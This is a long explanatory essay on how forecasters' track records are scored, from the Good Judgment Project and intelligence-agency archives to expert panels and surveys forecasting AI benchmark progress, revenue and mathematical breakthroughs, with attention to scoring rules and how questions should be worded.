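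The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won the tournament. In *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock reports that the project beat the control group's score by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat the other universities' teams by between 30% and 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. These are the winner's own figures, but the project later deposited its forecasts in a public archive at Harvard, so outsiders can check much of the work behind them.

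Much of the margin came from how the project combined its volunteers' answers. Its statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. This makes sense when people hold different information. If ten people each arrive at 70% from a different clue, someone with all ten clues would be more confident. One formula turns an average of p into p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which moves 70% to 84%. If the ten people had all read the same article, the push would make the combined forecast too extreme.

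The tournament produced good evidence for the statisticians' formula for combining forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the amateur volunteers knew better than professional intelligence analysts. The most famous claim about the tournament is that the amateurs beat analysts who could read classified reports. The comparison was with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where analysts traded on the same questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited the win to superforecasters, but was later corrected to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts. The paper also notes that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market.

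### Picking the superforecasters

After each year, the project called its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in elite teams. This is a questionable way to find skill because, with thousands of contestants, some of the people at the top got there by luck, as Aldous's simulated tournament showed. If luck was the whole explanation, the superforecasters' scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year.

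Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row. Some luck was involved, because by Tetlock's count about 30% of them dropped out of the top 2% from one year to the next. The project also gave the winners better teammates as soon as it picked them, and good teammates improve scores by themselves. The lasting lead therefore shows the combined effect of selecting talented people and helping them, and cannot be credited to talent alone.

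Evidence on the ordinary volunteers is cleaner, because the project assigned them to training and to teams at random. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training and teamwork both raised accuracy. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average several estimates. Trained volunteers scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of the tournament, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Skill was consistent over time, and the better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, better informed about politics and more open-minded.

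Superforecasters earned that label through a few years of accurate forecasts on geopolitical questions, which does not make them authorities on every subject. They later underestimated progress in AI.

### Grading an agency's own archive

Unlike the tournament volunteers, who knew they would be scored, a Canadian agency's intelligence analysts made forecasts in the reports they wrote for their jobs. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from reports dated March 2005 to December 2011 with events and found that about three-quarters were right.

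The agency had made this possible by assigning numerical values to its phrases. Mandel quotes examples in Policy Options, with sensitive details removed. One report judged it "very unlikely", or one chance in ten, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. That forecast has an event, a period and a probability, so it is almost as easy to score as a tournament question.

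The analysts were well calibrated and good at telling what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, the opposite of what Tetlock had found, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy. This may be because intelligence analysts have to answer to a superior for false alarms, while television pundits usually do not. Underconfidence is easy to correct using an archive of past forecasts and their outcomes. If events that an agency marks as 75% likely happen 90% of the time, its readers can learn to read 75% as 90%.

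An agency that writes its own forecasts can choose easy ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined this directly in a set of 3,622 forecasts. The analysts did as well on the reports' headline judgments as on the rest, which counts against the suspicion that they were padding the record with easy calls. But only 2,013 of the forecasts used a phrase that the researchers could turn into a number. The other 44% were too vague to score and may have been less accurate.

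Converting words into numbers also has problems. In an American study, outsiders read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that study, notes that the readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions of the questions, and therefore questions whether the exercise measured the reports at all. Words also convey less information than numbers. When researchers rounded 764,448 numerical forecasts to the precision of common phrases such as "likely", the forecasts became less accurate.

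The Canadian record is still not auditable because the reports are secret. An outsider can read the method and the totals but cannot check whether a given forecast came true.

### Short questions and long ones

Tournament organisers want questions that can be answered within a year or so, but many important political questions take longer. A forecaster who is good at predicting whether a ceasefire will last until June may have nothing useful to say about the next 20 years. In Tetlock's data, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were at 100 days, but both periods are shorter than a year.

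The 2023 study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues is a rare test of forecasts over a longer period. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main project, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion, and which countries' borders would change. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

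Specialists on nuclear proliferation averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. They also beat a forecast of no change and a baseline that used the actual frequency of change. Specialists on borders did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). As the forecast period lengthened, borders became harder to predict about two and a half times faster than proliferation did.

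This shows that somebody can keep a 25-year record, but the evidence for long-range skill is thin. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. This rounding is a serious flaw for long-range questions, because a 1% annual risk, which becomes zero on this scale, adds up to about 63% over a century.

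### Accuracy and decisions

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, objects to the yes/no format itself. A yes/no forecast earns the same score however large the event turns out to be, but the losses from a war or a market crash have no fixed size. Taleb and Tetlock explain this difference in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013).

Suppose an insurer collects $1 in every quiet year and pays out $500 in one year out of a hundred. The forecast "no disaster this year" is correct 99% of the time, and a forecaster who gives it a 99% probability is perfectly calibrated. The insurer still loses about $4 a year on average. Taleb (2020), in *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs*, concludes that a good record on yes/no forecasts doesn't guarantee good results in practice, and that under some conditions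 a better record can go with worse results.

In the insurer's case, the 1% probability was the figure needed to reject the policy, since 1% of $500 is $5. Taleb's objection is harder to answer when nobody knows whether the loss will be $500 or $5 million. Tetlock replied in 2022 that tournaments grew out of the intelligence agencies' need for probabilities of particular events and were never meant to map worst cases. He argued that anyone who decides which catastrophes to guard against is already relying on unstated probabilities. He also conceded that the benefit of training and selection shrinks towards zero as events become rarer.

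That concession seems to settle most of the issues that matter for a track record. An organiser can partly answer Taleb by asking about several sizes of the same event, such as a war with more than 1,000 deaths, more than 100,000 and more than ten million. But the largest wars will almost never happen during a tournament, so nobody could collect enough cases to learn whose 1% forecasts were accurate.

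Decision makers can fail to use an accurate probability. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%. Obama said that it seemed like a coin flip. Tetlock discussed this in a class published by Edge (2015) and asked what Obama would have done if friends had given him the same estimates for a basketball game. Obama would probably have called it three to one. Ordering the raid may well have been right at either 50% or 75%, but a record of forecasts cannot show that because it does not include what the consequences of failure would have been.

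### Does keeping score make people better?

Gardner and Tetlock point to weather forecasters, who are among the best calibrated professionals researchers have studied. Weather forecasters state explicit probabilities and find out within a day or so whether it rained. Political experts rarely do either. But weather is also easier to predict a day ahead than politics is a year ahead, so this comparison can't show how much the explicit probabilities and quick feedback help.

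The tournament's training and teamwork experiments do not settle the question either, because every volunteer in them was scored. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues ran a more direct test, published in 2017. They randomly divided more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament into groups held accountable for their results, the quality of their reasoning, both, or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group, which was accountable for neither. Those judged on results did better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap widened over time.

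Judging forecasters on their reasoning had a different benefit. They wrote explanations that other people could use, and those who read them became more accurate.

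## Expert panels asked about AI: the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked superforecasters and subject specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, some due within a few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters hold different views about the distant future.

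Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The clearest misses were on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI models) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

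| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### Two scores for one gold medal

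The olympiad forecasts differ by only 6.3 percentage points, and the two main scoring rules treat that gap very differently:

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, as it happened | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Brier score, had AI missed gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log score, as it happened | −3.77 | −2.45 |
| Log score, had AI missed gold | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The Brier score cannot go above 1, and both groups scored close to that, so the superforecasters' score is only 14% worse than the experts'. Their log score is 54% worse. The gap between two log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and the experts thought gold was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the forecasts had been 50% and 56.3%, also 6.3 points apart, the gap would have been half as large on the Brier score and about a tenth as large on the log score.

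If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only slightly. Under either scoring rule, their forecast was better if the true chance of gold was below about 5%, and one medal is not enough to show that the chance was higher. The benchmark results add some evidence, but less than three independent misses would, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of AI model improved.

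### Equal overall, and beaten by simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

The climate questions help explain how the experts lost their lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so either group could rank first depending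 on the subject graded.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A forecast of no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so a method can score well on average across the 38 questions and still forecast AI badly.

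The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It also seems to have beaten a forecast of "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat extrapolating the trend. The group median, checked against a trend line, is therefore a better starting point for using the tournament's forecasts than any one expert's forecast.

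### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The short-run scores did not show whose views on existential risk to trust, though the Institute had hoped they would. Correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and luck in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest correlation detectable with 169 people. The result does rule out the claim that accurate forecasters give clearly higher or clearly lower probabilities of catastrophe than others.

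Views about timing may be easier to test than views about risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found, in another group of forecasters, that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Those benchmark forecasts can be checked within a year. But someone can expect human-level AI soon and think it safe, so being right about its speed is little evidence that they are right about the danger.

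The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids years of argument over the definition of AGI, but it makes the result depend on one person's opinion and on his still being available to give it.

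### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament also becomes dated. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and their answers don't show how quickly they changed their minds afterwards. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028, with new questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone replies each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

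Many questions ask for a quantity, such as a benchmark score. Panelists give low, middle and high figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively.

Such answers can be scored with a proper rule, though the Brier score does not fit them directly. The penalty for the low figure is the size of the miss, multiplied by 0.25 if the outcome is above the figure and by 0.75 if it is below. For example, the median expert's low figure for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 9%. An outcome of 13% would give a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, and an outcome of 5% would give 4 × 0.75 = 3 points. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the figure they believe the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. For the middle figure, the multiplier is 0.5 on both sides.

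### LEAP's medians so far

The Institute has pointed out some of LEAP's misses itself, and in December 2025 it looked forward to finding out which panelists were most accurate. The wider comparison below comes mostly from one of the panelists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, set his own forecasts and the panel's against outcomes up to October 2026:

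| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
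| US work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The forecast was too low on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited the panel's medians as evidence that experts expected major progress by 2027 or 2028. Seven months later, the best AI model had passed the forecast for 2030. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%.

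LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the panel's forecast for 2030, shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented below the article that the set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, which could partly be luck. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in six. The question also counts the best score of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. A score of 53%, or eight problems, is hard to explain by luck, because the same model would reach it less than 1% of the time.

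METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panelists were told that the figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, an Anthropic model. The panel's median forecasts were much more accurate than a forecast of no change, but people who replied in the last three days could have seen the result, so scoring the panel fairly requires the date of every answer. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

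The figure for AI use at work may be unfair to the panel. Murphy and colleagues gave respondents a starting value of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of another group's paper. A later version of that paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore predicting that AI use would double, but the revised data put it at about that level a year earlier. If the outcome of 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, and the forecasters overestimated growth even though their forecasts of the level look too low. Revised GDP figures cause the same problem, and LEAP could avoid it by archiving the data its panelists saw.

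A calibrated panel's medians should be too low about half the time. LEAP's were too low for nearly every question in the table, but these questions are not independent, and Todd chose which ones to show. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The evidence is therefore strong that the panel underestimated what AI models can do, but not that it underestimated everything about AI.

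Todd's explanation of his misses probably applies to other forecasters. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. Early on, scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20% and represents much more progress than a rise from 10% to 12%.

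### Asking the same people again

In that spring 2026 survey, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. It had asked panelists in the summer of 2025 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Comparing the same people matters because a panel's average can also change when different people reply.

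The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and on one question they now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for a model that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. They seem to have adjusted after underestimating AI in 2022, but it will not be clear for several years whether they adjusted by the right amount.

In some LEAP questions, panelists forecast the panel's own future opinion. For example, AGI counts as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that it does, using a definition that involves beating strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Because the 2050 date is conditional, these answers imply only a 40% chance of this by 2050 (80% times 50%). Since the experts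 put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, their answers imply even odds some time around 2057.

The Institute itself once misdescribed a question of this type. It had asked what share of panelists would say in December 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", and the experts' average for "rapid" was 23%. The Institute reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, records that it corrected the wording after a reader objected. An expert who is sure that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" and 60 will choose "moderate" sees almost no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer.

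### When would AI solve a famous problem?

Mathematics produced the largest miss. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved before AI was applied to them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, estimates that the effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

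That is 28 years early, if the solution matches the milestone the researchers were asked about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording from the 2023 survey. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, the AI must "solve one without more input from humans". Researchers estimated when this would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the questions stay almost identical from year to year, so the 2024 wording should be the same. By that definition, the milestone may have been reached before September 2026, since a lab that finished then could probably have started months earlier.

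Two other groups asked about nearly the same event:

| | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | A lab could get an AI to solve a famous problem without further human input | About 2054 |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists in solving one | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | An AI working independently solves one, or proves it undecidable, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |

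Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has the strictest wording and the earlier of the two dates, which suggests that who was asked mattered more than how the question was worded, though only 17 people had forecast on it. The wording still determines which proofs count. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, on 20 November 2026 (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). His proof easily meets LEAP's criteria, but whether it meets those of AI Impacts depends on how much he contributed.

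On LEAP's question, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, for a score worse than 0.49. A yes/no question with a 2040 deadline also gives no extra credit for expecting the proof in 2026. Todd had forecast a 7% chance by December 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

The researchers' forecast of 2054 also doesn't show how uncertain they were. In the 2023 survey, each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a task, AI Impacts fitted a curve to them, and the published date is where the average of all the curves reaches 50%. That average might have been a few percent in 2026, and a proper score would use that probability instead of the gap between 2026 and 2054. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives access to the questions and anonymised answers, so an outsider can calculate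 the probability for that survey. The 2023 date for a famous proof was about 2050, so the researchers' forecast had moved later in the survey taken less than two years before the event.

Small changes in question format substantially change these surveys' results. In 2023, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. AI Impacts averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. AI Impacts describes its results as rough estimates, and the typical respondent spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey.

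A list of open problems, closed and graded in advance, makes for a better test than one famous example. FrontierMath's organisers now keep one, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives its state in the autumn of 2026:

| Grade given in advance | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

AI alone solved five of the ten solved problems on the FrontierMath list, and people working with AI solved the other five. The 39 unsolved problems are as useful to a forecaster as the ten solved ones. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 papers on open problems in October 2026, but that count cannot be turned into a success rate without the number of problems attempted. A panel could predict today how many of the 39 FrontierMath problems will be solved by the end of 2027, and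 anyone could check the answer.

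## Writing questions about AI that can be decided: the AI Digest survey for 2025

Most questions about AI are harder to grade than open mathematics problems, where a proof either holds or fails. The answers depend on something less stable, such as a company's own risk ratings, the current version of a benchmark or last quarter's revenue. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, learned this from a survey about 2025 that it ran with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the wording of the questions, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

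Most respondents came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what experts in general believed. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Best figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
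|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
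| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, but only 58% did on revenue. The benchmark ranges were decently calibrated, but this is weak evidence of skill because all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome.

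### When a company changes its own ratings

OpenAI used to rate its models' risks in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The organisers asked how likely each rating was to rise by a set amount. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scheme and dropped persuasion as an area, so the organisers annulled the persuasion question. The median forecast on it was 40%.

Read literally, the question would have resolved No, because the organisers had asked whether OpenAI would report a rating of "high" or above for persuasion, and it never did. But a No would have rewarded respondents for OpenAI dropping the category, which had little to do with how persuasive the models were. One more sentence would have prevented the problem: "If OpenAI stops rating persuasion before any model reaches High, this question resolves No." Respondents could then have allowed for that chance in their forecasts. A rule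 to annul the question would have worked equally well, provided they knew about it beforehand.

The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a larger effect on the scores. In May 2025 the organisers expected to annul it too, because the new scheme covered only biological and chemical risks. OpenAI later classed its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes, and the organisers resolved the question as Yes. The median forecast had been 30%, for a Brier score of 0.49. On the two undisputed questions, the median forecasts of 60% and 65% had an average score of 0.14. Adding the weapons question raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

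Both rulings were defensible, so the organisers needed a clause saying what happens if the category is replaced, such as "if OpenAI replaces this category, the closest new one counts, and a named person decides which it is."

### Starting points that moved

OpenAI announced its o3 model three weeks after the survey opened, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. About a third of the respondents on the final leaderboard had answered before the announcement. Their median was about 30 percentage points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% came within a point of the outcome partly because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

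To prevent this, the organisers could have let everyone revise until a closing date and scored only the final answers. They did record when people answered, so outsiders can at least examine the two groups separately.

The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, whereas the outcome depended on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. The question should have specified "as measured by Epoch AI" for the starting score as well as the final one. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

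The survey's starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, relied on an August 2024 report for OpenAI. The three companies' actual total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. If respondents multiplied the starting figure by a growth factor, as many of their written explanations suggest, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest is growth they did not expect, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

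A question about growth would have made the old figure harmless:

> By what factor will the three companies' combined revenue for December 2025 exceed their combined revenue for December 2024, using the figures available on 31 January 2026?

Even that wording leaves room for dispute about what counts as revenue. After the survey closed, xAI acquired the social network X, and the organisers had to clarify that they would estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. A question about "publicly reported" revenue needs to specify which report counts and the date on which the grader will read it.

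### Which result counts?

The organisers asked for the best score on "the original 7" RE-Bench tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 is the average score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. If the model had made no progress on the missing two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If it had reached the estimated maximum on both, the average could have been as high as 1.53, depending on which two were missing. The range from 0.81 to 1.53 overlaps four of the six brackets in Manifold's prediction-market version of the question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. The median forecast of 1.1 is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than its closeness to 1.13 suggests.

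The organisers could have written that a score on at least five tasks would count if nobody published a score on all seven. They could also have set a deadline for late results, since nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, two of the strongest models of late 2025, on RE-Bench when Epoch AI wrote up the survey.

Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they never considered the limit, although the background notes discussed it. It would probably be best to show the maximum beside the answer box and ask respondents to confirm any higher forecast. Rejecting higher forecasts would be a mistake because the maximum is only an estimate.

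For OSWorld, Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the best AI from below the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks to just above it. That comparison is loose, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of them use live data from the web. A better question would have specified a version of the benchmark, a date after which corrections no longer counted, and a fallback in case nobody ran that version.

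The survey's rule on repeated attempts worked as intended. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but that was the best of five attempts at each problem. The organisers had decided to accept only single attempts on this benchmark, because a programmer repairing real software cannot see the hidden tests and submit whichever attempt passes. They allowed repeated attempts on RE-Bench, because the human engineers there could also see their scores.

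Such rules matter more now that models depend heavily on the software around them, called a harness, which manages their notes and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar games with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A question about the "best score" would have two answers unless it specified the harness.

The organisers tightened their wording for 2026. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces one of the new questions, about how quickly METR's measure of task length grows. If METR replaces its tasks with a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the new set counts. A model that came out in 2026 can count even if METR tests it later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision.

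Lifland also decided the outcomes for 2025 and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity removes any public reward for a favourable ruling, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether his rulings helped his own forecasts.

### A forecaster marks her own work

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's revenue instead of December's multiplied by twelve. She doubts that this caused the error, because she had multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate.

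In January 2026 she published ten forecasts without a benchmark to settle them. They covered five kinds of task, each with an easier version that she thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. She marked them early, in August, in a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Easier task (80%) | August verdict | Harder task (20%) | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
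| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Write a visual novel as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably done | Write one better than a game she admires | Not yet |
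| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad | Done | Write a paper that could appear in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference | Disputed |

Cotra at first announced that the journal forecast had been beaten, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Several people replied on X that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She then called the forecast ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September has since removed any doubt about the mathematics, but it does not resolve the objection about writing.

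A 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer is Yes and 0.04 if it is No. The ruling on this one paper therefore changes her average over ten forecasts by 0.06. If all her probabilities were exactly right, her expected average would be 0.16.

Cotra's wording required only that the paper "could get published", so somebody has to guess what a journal's editors would do. Requiring an acceptance letter would remove the guesswork, but top mathematics journals often take a year or more to decide, so the answer for 2026 would probably be No however good the paper was. A better question would be whether an AI will solve one of a list of open problems that editors have already called worthy of a top journal. Another would be whether three named editors, reading an AI's unedited paper, would send it to referees.

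Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that an AI probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer.

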